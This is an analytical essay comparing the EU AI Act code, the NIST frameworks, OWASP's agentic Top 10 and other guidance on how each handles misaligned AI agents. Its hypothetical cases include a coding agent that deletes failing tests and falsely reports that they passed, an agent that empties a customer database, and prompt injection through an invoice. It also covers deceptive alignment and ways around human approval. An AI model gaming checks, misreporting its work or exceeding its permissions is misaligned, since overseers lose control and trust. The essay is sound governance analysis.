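The code defines deception without referring to what a model knows or intends. The definition covers behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", such as deliberately performing worse after detecting a test. The hiring agent's slanted summaries would also count. A model that always gets the same fact wrong by mistake might count too, because it also produces false beliefs systematically. The glossary does not define collusion, so providers have to decide how to distinguish it from ordinary cooperation between agents.

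To judge whether a model is misaligned with human intent, an evaluator needs to know what the intent was. The code helps by requiring signatories to give a report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, before they release a model. The report sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which requests it should refuse. An evaluator can compare the model's behaviour with that document, which is much easier than comparing it with human values in general.

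The signatory must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, and it may release the model only if they are. For each of the four specified risks, it must set measurable tiers based on capabilities and, if it chooses, propensities. A company could therefore put two equally capable models in the same tier even if only one of them tended to evade monitoring. This caution is reasonable because a model that behaves well in tests may be hiding its tendencies, whereas evidence that it can break into a server is easier to interpret. But a company that relied on capabilities alone could give itself little credit for making a model better aligned, so it would have less reason to try.

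Besides using capability tiers, signatories must monitor their models after release. They must also give independent evaluators access to the models, including versions with the fewest safeguards and the reasoning that models write out before answering. The code's security rules count AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

### What the Commission can enforce now

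The two sets of rules have moved at very different speeds. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply.

The EU AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the new dates, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the dates for models.

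| Date | What applies from then on |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

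The provider of the hiring agent therefore has about a year before Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards were late.

Enforcement has begun for the most capable models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

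In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but it still has to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

Recent requests show that the Commission is using the model rules to ask about agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Checking the answers will take expertise, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts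 Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

### Agents that fall between the rules

The agent that deleted the rental company's customer records would probably escape the high-risk rules, because correcting addresses and filing contracts are not listed uses. Coding agents are in a similar position. Nannini and colleagues link them to transparency duties and, in some cases, to the EU's law on the security of digital products, but not to the high-risk category. Yet Gardhouse and Oueslati report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud service.

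The high-risk list is based on how sensitive a decision is, but the damage an agent can do depends largely on its permissions. An agent that can only rank job applicants is high-risk, while one that can erase a company's entire database may not be. The list can be defended because being unfairly refused a job affects a person's fundamental rights, whereas a lost database is mainly a commercial matter that companies can handle through contracts and insurance. That defence is weaker when the database holds other people's records, though data protection law also covers accidental loss of personal data.

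A provider may sell an agent for general office work with no listed use in mind, but the rental company could still use the agent to sort job applications. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. The rental company would then have to manage the risks of an agent that it did not build and whose training it knows nothing about.

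The rules for the most capable models do not close this gap, because they bind the provider of the model. The code states that it does not apply to providers of AI systems as such. It requires signatories to consider how others might foreseeably build their models into larger systems, and it lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as sources of risk. The model's provider therefore has to consider customers who let agents delete records, but the firm that grants an agent this permission has no matching duty under the model rules.

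In the case of the deleted records, the cause also affects whether the model's provider could have found the problem. If the provider trained the model on the misleading score, its evaluations should look for the resulting tendency. If the firm that built the agent introduced the score in later training, the original model did not have that tendency, so the provider could not have found it. If the cause was a faulty filter written one Monday, it would probably never appear in an assessment of systemic risk.

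The gap is narrower when one company makes both the model and the agent. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the AI Office directly supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The code also requires signatories to monitor their models inside their own products. One authority can therefore review the evidence about both the model and the agent, but this does not make a coding agent a high-risk system.

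Interactions between different companies' agents are harder still. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* points out that testing a single model for a tendency to collude cannot reveal behaviour that arises only when models interact. It cites an experiment in which a combination of two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The experiment shows that testing models separately can miss a danger that appears when somebody combines them. It studied adversaries who misuse combinations of safe models, so it is not evidence that agents collude of their own accord.

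### Whether the existing definitions are enough

The Commission responds to such concerns by saying that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents, so the rules for both apply to them. Even agents outside the high-risk category are subject to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and they may have to disclose that they are AI. But the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if necessary.

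Its critics do not really dispute the definitions. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. Nannini and colleagues also think the existing framework addresses the risks in principle, and they advise providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. The Commission is right that the Act covers agents. But a ban on manipulation would not have protected the rental company's records, and providers learn little from the Act's scope about what they must do to keep an agent under control.

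Technical standards and guidance could supply some of the missing detail without a new law. Gardhouse and Oueslati want standards that explain how human oversight should work for an autonomous agent and how to measure accuracy in tasks with no single right answer. They also want the AI Office to issue guidance on which uses of a model its provider should foresee, what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for agents, and who is responsible when interactions between several agents cause harm. The May 2026 draft guidelines, which appeared after their article, address a narrower question. They treat linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as one system but do not help with agents that have no such purpose.

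Other proposals would change the classification. Nugteren discusses one by Yousefi and colleagues that would make any highly autonomous system high-risk, whatever its field of use. The Commission can already add uses to Annex III, so part of this might be possible without rewriting the Act. But a simple autonomy threshold would be crude, since an agent that searches the web all night without supervision may be harmless. Nugteren suggests also considering whether an agent can start tasks on its own initiative and how sensitive its tools are. By that standard, an agent's permission to delete every customer record would matter more than its assigned task of tidying up addresses.

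## The NIST framework: risk as a missing quality of the system

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Unlike the EU AI Act, it assigns no duties to particular companies, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

NIST defines risk by the likelihood of an event and the size of its consequences. The definition is the same whether the event comes from an error, an attack or a misaligned agent, but the cause still affects the estimate. A faulty filter might delete the rental company's customer records once in ten years, whereas an agent that had learned to prefer empty records would delete them again soon after the staff restored them.

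The framework groups harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. The deletion would harm the rental company, and also its customers if the company could no longer trace their deposits. If hundreds of firms used the same agent, the damage might spread through the building trade's supply chain, which would count as harm to an ecosystem. The victims would be the same whether the cause was the faulty filter, the thief's invoice or the misleading score.

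### Seven qualities of a trustworthy system

NIST lists seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system. The system is valid and reliable, meaning it suits its intended use and works dependably. It is safe, and it can resist attacks and recover from them. Somebody is accountable for it, and people can find out how it was made and make sense of its outputs. It also protects privacy and is fair, with harmful bias kept under control. Neglecting these qualities can make harm more likely or more severe, so an organisation that follows the framework looks for qualities that its system lacks.

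This works well for two versions of the rental company example. The agent with the faulty filter was unreliable, because a reliable system performs "as required, without failure". The agent that followed the thief's invoice was insecure. The agent trained on the misleading score is harder to place. It was arguably unsafe, since a safe system does not endanger property, and it was invalid, since nobody intended the database to be emptied. But it was consistent, and it would have passed any test that used that score. None of the seven qualities is about whether a system pursues what people wanted it to.

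NIST's definition of an AI system may help explain this. It describes a system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of objectives". Misalignment is a problem with the objectives themselves, which the definition takes as given.

### A coding agent under the four functions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *map* covers the system's context and possible impacts, *measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *manage* covers responding to the risks. They contain 72 numbered outcomes in total. NIST says these are not a checklist and not necessarily a sequence of steps.

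Suppose the rental company uses a coding agent to maintain its booking website. The agent can edit the code, run automated tests and publish changes. Its developer rewarded it in training whenever the tests passed, and it learned to remove any test it could not pass. It now introduces a bug that charges some customers twice, deletes the test that would have caught the bug, and reports that all tests passed.

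Under *govern*, the company decides who oversees the agent (GOVERN 3.2) and adopts a policy on risks from suppliers (GOVERN 6.1). A careful manager could use that policy to ask how the developer trained the agent, and so learn about the reward for passing tests. But the only supplier risk named in GOVERN 6.1 is infringement of intellectual property and other rights, so a manager who followed its wording would ask about copyright instead.

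*Map* starts with the agent's intended purpose. NIST notes that early decisions about a system's purposes and objectives can alter its behaviour, which comes close to describing goal misspecification. The company then documents the potential costs of "expected or realized AI errors" and of the system's functionality and trustworthiness (MAP 3.2). It also estimates the likelihood and size of each identified impact, using public incident reports (MAP 5.1). Staff who had read about PocketOS would list a deleted database. They would be less likely to list deleted tests, because people looking for errors in a coding agent tend to think of bad code.

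A risk left out at this stage is also left out of *measure*. The company chooses ways to measure the risks it listed, starting with the most significant, and documents any it will not or cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1). This rule is sensible, but it can't cover risks nobody has thought of, so if tampering with tests is not on the list, the company will neither measure it nor document that it went unmeasured.

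The company should also show that the agent is valid, reliable and safe under realistic conditions (MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6). An obvious measure for a coding agent is the share of tests its code passes, and this agent would score very well. NIST warns that measurements can be "oversimplified, gamed" or relied upon in unexpected ways. The warning appears in a passage on how institutions develop metrics, so most readers will probably assume that people do the gaming.

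Two other provisions fit this case better. MEASURE 3.1 provides for tracking unanticipated and emergent risks by comparing intended and actual performance, and MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. A programmer who compared the agent's reports with its actual changes would soon notice the missing tests. The framework allows such a check, but the company has to think of it.

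Once customers complain about the double charges, the *manage* function is useful whatever the cause. The company should have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk (MANAGE 2.3). It should also have people and mechanisms ready to override or switch off a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4). But no outcome covers testing whether an agent would interfere with the switch, and the 2023 framework doesn't list finding the root cause of an incident as a separate outcome. The company could restore the deleted test, fix the bug and restart the agent, and the agent would then remove the next inconvenient test.

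### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and uses through documents called profiles. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, covers models that generate text, images, code and other content. It names twelve risks and suggests actions for each. An agent that acts against its instructions could fall under several of these risks, but mostly because of the damage it does.

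| Risk | Would an agent acting against its instructions fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Only if it made weapons knowledge easier to obtain |
| Confabulation (confident falsehoods) | Partly, if it gave a false account of its work |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Only if it produced such content |
| Data privacy | Only if it exposed or misused personal data |
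| Environmental impacts | Hardly, except through wasted computing |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Only if its results were discriminatory or too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Partly, if people trusted it too much |
| Information integrity | Only if it helped to spread false or misleading content |
| Information security | Partly, if it damaged data or code |
| Intellectual property | Only if it copied protected work or exposed trade secrets |
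| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Only if it produced such content |
| Value chain and component integration | Partly, if the tendency came with a bought-in model |

NIST's category of confabulation includes outputs that diverge from the user's prompt, which might describe some misaligned behavior. But NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of how models predict the next word, and its suggested remedies include verifying sources and citations. Those checks would not reveal that a coding agent had learned to hide its failures.

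Under information security, the profile mainly covers attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection. One suggested action lists "autonomous agents" as a security threat, between reverse engineering and model theft. It's unclear whether this means an attacker's agents or the organisation's own. Another action is to test whether "the model may misuse" its hacking abilities or knowledge of weapons. Taken literally, this makes the model the wrongdoer, although the profile's description of the weapons risk is about malicious people.

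Value chain risks would cover a fault that came from a supplier. NIST observes that when a system has many third-party components, it may be hard to attribute a problem in its behaviour to any one of them. This fits the rental company's position, but it concerns the source of the fault rather than its type.

Some of the suggested actions would help with misalignment, but NIST lists them under other risks. Under information security and value chain, it recommends protocols for deactivating a system when necessary. Under information integrity and harmful bias, it recommends using interpretability methods, which help people understand why a model produced an output, to "verify alignment with intended purpose". A company that worked through the profile risk by risk might decide that information integrity and harmful bias mattered little for a coding agent, and so skip the interpretability action,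 one of the most relevant in the document.

A footnote gives one way to sort the twelve risks into malfunction, misuse, and risks to society or ecosystems. This grouping is based partly on an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. The malfunction group includes confabulation, bias and privacy failures, but not loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues put under malfunctions in 2026.

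NIST's profile focuses on risks already supported by empirical evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This rule was defensible in July 2024, but the UN's scientific panel has since reported growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, so that risk no longer counts as speculative by NIST's own standard.

### The category that NIST did not add

An earlier draft had included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and deceptive behaviour by AI systems in its definition of human-AI configuration, according to JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*. They were an odd fit, since most of that category concerns people who trust AI too much, trust it too little or become attached to it.

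In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, asked for misalignment to have its own category. MIRI argued that strong economic incentives favored building systems that plan far ahead and act more independently, which would make them harder to oversee. NIST did not add the category, and it removed the phrase about misalignment from the definition, so the final list was less explicit than the draft.

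MIRI's proposal defined misalignment risks too broadly, as those that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviours do not match human values, intentions or expectations. The faulty filter would qualify, because nobody expected it to select every account, and so would most confabulations. The category would therefore have overlapped with much of the existing list. NIST could have narrowed it to harmful tendencies that a system acquires in training and carries from one task to the next. The narrower category would still have covered the agent that deletes tests, but it would not have included every bug.

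### NIST's work on agents in 2026

In January 2026 NIST returned to the subject as a matter of security. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which invited developers, users and security researchers to describe the threats to agents and the defences against them. It lists three kinds of risk that come from the models inside agents:

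- attacks through data, such as prompt injection or poisoned training data
- backdoors that somebody has deliberately placed in a model
- harmful behaviour by "uncompromised models", for example those that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives"

NIST therefore mentions agents that do harm without an attacker. The coding agent that made the tests pass by deleting them was engaged in specification gaming, a term that includes reward hacking.

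The request covers such behaviour only as a threat to the traditional concerns of computer security, which are keeping data secret (confidentiality), correct (integrity) and accessible (availability). The lost customer records would count as a loss of availability, and deleting tests would probably count as damage to the code's integrity. The hiring agent that left candidates' weaknesses out of its summaries fits less easily, because it altered no files and gave nobody unauthorised access.

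Misaligned objectives appear in the background section but not in NIST's numbered questions. Several questions are still relevant to them, namely those about human approval for consequential actions, technical limits on where an agent can act, and ways to undo its actions. An agent's owner could use all of these measures without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

Princeton University objected in its response that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because they can behave differently each time they run. Its example is an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, so a customer could keep asking until it agrees. Princeton also found that agents often handle real technical failures well but can fail when somebody rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. The criticism is fair, since the request's examples of harm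 without an attacker leave out ordinary unreliability, and the 2023 framework had made reliability the foundation of trustworthiness.

NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents present new security threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting agents. Respondents also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

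The most common position among respondents was that NIST should add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than create a new regime, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft were among those who held this view. The gaps in the existing frameworks therefore matter more, because an addition on agent security could leave the twelve risks unchanged.

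In February the same NIST center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars: industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Research on identity could help establish which agent deleted a file and on whose authority, but it would not show whether the agent tends to delete files.

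The initiative's results are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises institutions to take part early because practical standards may later influence procurement requirements and how supervisors act. A bank might then have to show its regulator that it had followed the voluntary guidance. The framework itself is due for a formal review no later than 2028.

### Berkeley's profile for agents

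In February 2026, without waiting for NIST, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which builds on the NIST framework. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that they did so because approaches centred on the model cannot adequately address systems that make decisions independently. For example, the coding agent's habit of removing failing tests is much more harmful when the agent can publish changes than it would be in a model that only suggested code.

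The Berkeley profile makes loss of control a distinct, high-priority category of risk, according to *The loss of control problem*, a blog post by the corporate governance company Speeki. A company using NIST's list of twelve risks has to piece this risk together from information security, value chain and other headings.

The profile also adds guidance on the *measure* function. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* argues that the tests most organisations use do not reliably detect collusion between agents, the pursuit of goals over long periods, or deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. This is plausible, because models in experiments have behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. A deceptively aligned coding agent might leave every test in place during a trial and start deleting tests a month later.

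Naming these risks has a practical effect even where good tests do not exist. Once an organisation lists loss of control as a risk, MEASURE 1.1 applies, and the organisation must choose a way to measure it or document that it has not done so. But the Berkeley profile is as voluntary as the framework it extends, and it is not a NIST publication.

### Whether the framework should name causes

The case for leaving causes out is that NIST wrote the framework for everyone. NIST meant it to be "universally applicable to any AI technology" and to offer a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. A bakery that uses AI to forecast demand for bread doesn't need an entry on deceptive alignment. Small organisations already find risk management harder than large ones do, and a longer list would add to their work. Leaving causes out also helps in an emergency, when there is no time to diagnose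 them.

The framework does identify the causes of some risks, however. NIST divides bias by its source into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can occur without any intent to discriminate. Under security, it names data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. NIST evidently thought organisations would handle these problems better if they knew their causes, and the same reasoning applies to misalignment. For example, a company that has heard of specification gaming knows to check whether its coding agent has changed the tests.

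There is little evidence on how much difference this would make in practice. In 2023 NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work. Companies can easily treat a named risk as a formality. A small company might copy a sentence about misalignment from its supplier's brochure and never check the agent's changes.

NIST would probably do better to leave the general framework as it is and name misalignment in a profile for agents, which the bakery could ignore. Its January request already has suitable wording, though NIST would need to extend that wording beyond security. The rental company would then have a reason to ask its supplier what the coding agent's training had rewarded, and to keep the tests where the agent could not edit them.

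## Agentic security guidance: risk as a path of attack

Security guidance for agents usually starts with an attacker and traces the path from the attacker to the damage. A specialist hired by the rental company would first list everything its records agent can reach: the customer database, the contract files, and the inbox where invoices arrive. The specialist would then list the people who might exploit that access, such as a dismissed employee or the thief with the false names, and work out how far the damage could spread, known as the blast radius. The result is a threat model, which the company would use to decide what to protect first.

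The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies in five countries, describes a case like this. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. To see that the minor tool was dangerous, the organisation would have had to trace the path from it to the payments.

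Treating risk as a path of attack works very well for the thief's invoice. It is harder to apply to the faulty filter and the misleading score, because neither starts with an attacker.

### The OWASP list

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with help from more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, defines each item in one line. Most of the definitions mention attackers or manipulation, but some of the risks can arise without either.

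| Item | What goes wrong | Does it need an attacker? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent goal hijack | Someone steers the agent towards a different objective | Yes |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Usually, but an ambiguous request might be enough |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on access it should not have | Not for the leak itself |
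| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is hostile or compromised | Yes |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | No, though attackers can trigger it |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone plants false information that distorts the agent's later work | Yes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Yes |
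| Cascading failures | A fault in one place spreads to other agents | No |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much | Usually |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose and does harm | Accounts differ |

Cascading failures are the clearest case of harm from error alone, since Sotiropoulos defines them as starting from "a single fault or malicious event". In his example, an agent that monitors a network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut systems down, so the organisation causes its own outage. The outage would be the same whether an attacker fooled the first agent or the agent hallucinated.

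The faulty filter at the rental company, however, was a single agent's error in one database, and it did not cascade. The closest item on the list is probably unexpected code execution, because the agent wrote a script and ran it without review. The incident fits the description in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, which covers agents that run unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". It fits less well with Sotiropoulos's definition, in which crafted prompts or poisoned inputs trigger the code. A plain error by a single agent, which may be the most common failure, therefore has no obvious place on the list. OWASP set out to rank security risks, so this is more a limit of scope than a mistake, but a company that used the list as its only inventory of risks would have a large gap in its coverage.

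The items also overlap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies the OWASP items to 451 incidents and assigns an average of 2.14 items per incident. Only 101 incidents have a single item. This overlap is fine for a searchable index, which is how the registry uses the list, but not for counting incidents.

### Whether a rogue agent must be compromised first

The rogue agents item is the most relevant to misalignment, but descriptions of it differ on whether somebody has to tamper with the agent first. In *Rogue agents*, the security company Snyk defines them as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. TechRepublic describes them as "compromised or misaligned". *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of security frameworks, shortens the item to "rogue agent misalignment",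 without mentioning compromise.

OWASP's own people have described the item both with and without an attacker. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario ties it to agents that showed "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and gives the Replit deletion as its example, without mentioning an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the one-line definition begins "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals", on a slide still labelled "Release Candidate". A later slide describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised" and lists the causes as repeated injections, compromised components and behavioural drift, which can happen without an outsider.

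*OWASP ASI10*, a summary of the item by the security vendor PointGuard AI, helps to reconcile these versions. According to the summary, an outside attack "can initiate the drift", but an agent is rogue because of how it acts afterwards. The patterns it lists include reward hacking. In one of its scenarios, which requires no attack, an agent told to minimise costs deletes the production backups because storage costs money.

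So the item does not require prior compromise, and it covers the rental company's agent with the misleading score. The phrase "malicious or compromised" is still unfortunate, because the agent that emptied the database was neither. A manager who read only the short definition could reasonably conclude that the item did not apply to an agent with a clean security record.

*The Agent Incident Registry* broadens the item in a different way, by including agents that an adversary operates. If the thief bought an agent and used it to break into the rental company's systems, the registry would count the incident as a rogue agent, even though the agent did what its user wanted. A rise in the registry's count of rogue agents could therefore reflect more misalignment or more crime.

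### Safety and security failures at Microsoft

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, whose members attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. It distinguishes safety failures from security failures, and failures unique to agents from those that already existed. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers apply to machinery by asking how each part could fail and what would follow. The method doesn't require an attacker, so a scheme with a separate category for safety failures can include the faulty filter and the misleading score without treating them as attacks.

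The next edition moved towards attackers. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes:

- compromise of the outside components that an agent relies on
- hijacking of its goal
- false claims of identity or permission between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- misleading material introduced early in a long session
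- abuse of plugins and of the protocol that connects models to tools
- disclosure of the system's internal details

The last can happen when somebody simply asks, but it matters mainly because it helps an attacker plan. All seven are security failures.

This follows from the evidence behind the update, which came from twelve months in which Microsoft's red team attacked agents already in use. Such work teaches a team much more about attacks than about what an agent does when left alone to pursue a badly chosen score, so the lack of new safety failures is not evidence that such failures are rare.

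Concentrating on attackers makes practical sense. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that OWASP's latest survey of the field lists real vulnerabilities and breaches, where the previous year's edition listed plausible threats. But the finding in the article's title covers only security failures, so it might leave out an agent that empties a database on its own initiative.

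According to Cyber Security News, OWASP argues in the same survey that safety and security cannot be separate disciplines once AI systems have autonomy and tools. The argument is convincing for containment, because the same permissions limit both a hijacked agent and a misaligned one. Microsoft's original distinction between safety and security is more useful for testing, because it lets a company that tests only against attackers see that it hasn't tested for safety.

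### Where a hijacked agent belongs

Security specialists agree that an agent hijacked through prompt injection is being used to carry out someone else's attack, but they differ on what to call it. Under the OWASP list, the thief's invoice is goal hijack, which Sotiropoulos describes as steering an agent "toward someone else's objectives". It is also tool misuse, because the agent used its legitimate power to delete.

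The classification of an incident can change. If the agent stored the thief's instruction in its long-term memory, the incident would also be memory poisoning. If the agent kept deleting records after the staff had removed the invoice, its behavior would match one of the patterns that PointGuard AI lists for rogue agents. Removing the invoice is enough to repair the original incident, but in these two cases the company has to clear the agent's memory or restore an earlier version of it.

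Microsoft's first taxonomy already covered instructions that arrive through outside content. The goal hijacking category Microsoft added in 2026 is narrower, applying when hostile instructions appear to fit the agent's legitimate task but redirect its final goal, "without fully compromising the underlying agent". The thief's order to delete every customer would be a poor fit, since it doesn't resemble the agent's task of tidying up addresses.

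The cyber agencies divide risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability) and put prompt injection under behaviour. They compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, meaning someone who abuses legitimate access. Their entry for "rogue agents" differs from OWASP's because it covers a compromised agent that spreads false information or harmful plans to other agents, and every cause they list for it is a form of attack. They put misalignment without an attacker under behaviour risks. Two people who report a "rogue agent" may therefore mean different things, which could cause confusion in an emergency.

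### Least agency

Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, limits each person or program to the access its job requires. The OWASP list extends this to *least agency*, which means an agent should also have no more autonomy than its task requires. Least privilege might keep the rental company's agent from opening the payroll files, while least agency might let it find duplicate customer records but require an employee to decide whether to merge them.

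These limits work even if nobody knows why the agent is deleting records. Suppose the company has 5,000 customer records and its software allows the agent to delete at most 20 a day. The faulty filter would still match every account, but 4,980 records would remain if somebody noticed the problem on the first day. The same limit would apply if the cause were the thief's instruction or the misleading score.

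It would then delete 20 more on Tuesday, and at that rate the database would last 250 days. Each day's deletions would be within the rules and might look like ordinary tidying. Snyk says of rogue agents in general that controls that check each action in isolation can miss a harmful pattern. The cap delays the loss by the same amount whatever the cause, but the company has to use that time to find out why the records are disappearing.

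The cyber agencies recommend many limits of this kind. They say that people should approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also say agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that lapses in managing privileges can change the impact of "a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic", so they are concerned with malfunctions as well as attackers.

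They go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out the rental company's agent, since customer records contain personal data. Many companies will probably ignore the advice, because the tasks where an agent saves the most work often involve sensitive data or important systems.

Human approval can also be bypassed, and Microsoft's red team exploited this failure more consistently than any other. People who receive too many requests start approving them without reading, and an attacker can split a harmful action into steps that each seem harmless. Microsoft therefore recommends that approval requests describe what the agent's tools will do, in a summary that does not rely on the agent's own account. This would also help against misalignment, because an employee would learn more from "delete 20 records, 18 of them with unpaid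 invoices" than from "routine clean-up".

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, builds a general scheme around similar limits. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises its four dimensions: assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. All four apply whether or not there is an attacker. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the aim as "reliable and safe" deployment, which is broader than security.

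The framework addresses risks including unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, according to Computer Weekly. An unauthorised action can come from an error, a hijacking or a misaligned goal, so the category covers all three versions of the deletion. To apply it, the company must say what it has authorised. The records agent had technical permission to delete any customer's record, but nobody had authorised it to delete them all, and software can enforce only the technical permission.

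The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they bought from someone else. The rental company could not excuse itself by blaming the thief or the developer's training. This gives the company a strong reason to set limits on the agent, but the framework does not provide a way to diagnose the agent's goals.

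### Testing for attackers and testing for goals

A threat model built around outside attackers fits poorly when the danger comes from the agent's own training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes threats by the attacker's position, knowledge and goal, and by how long the effect lasts. For reward hacking, it lists the position as "None (emergent)" and the knowledge as "N/A". The survey deserves credit for including reward hacking, but these two entries lack the information a tester would use to design a mock attack.

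The survey treats deceptive alignment as a supply-chain attack, because it relies on an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. That danger is real, but this treatment assumes that somebody planted the behaviour. If a model became deceptive through ordinary training, there would be no saboteur to find, and checking where the model came from would reveal nothing wrong.

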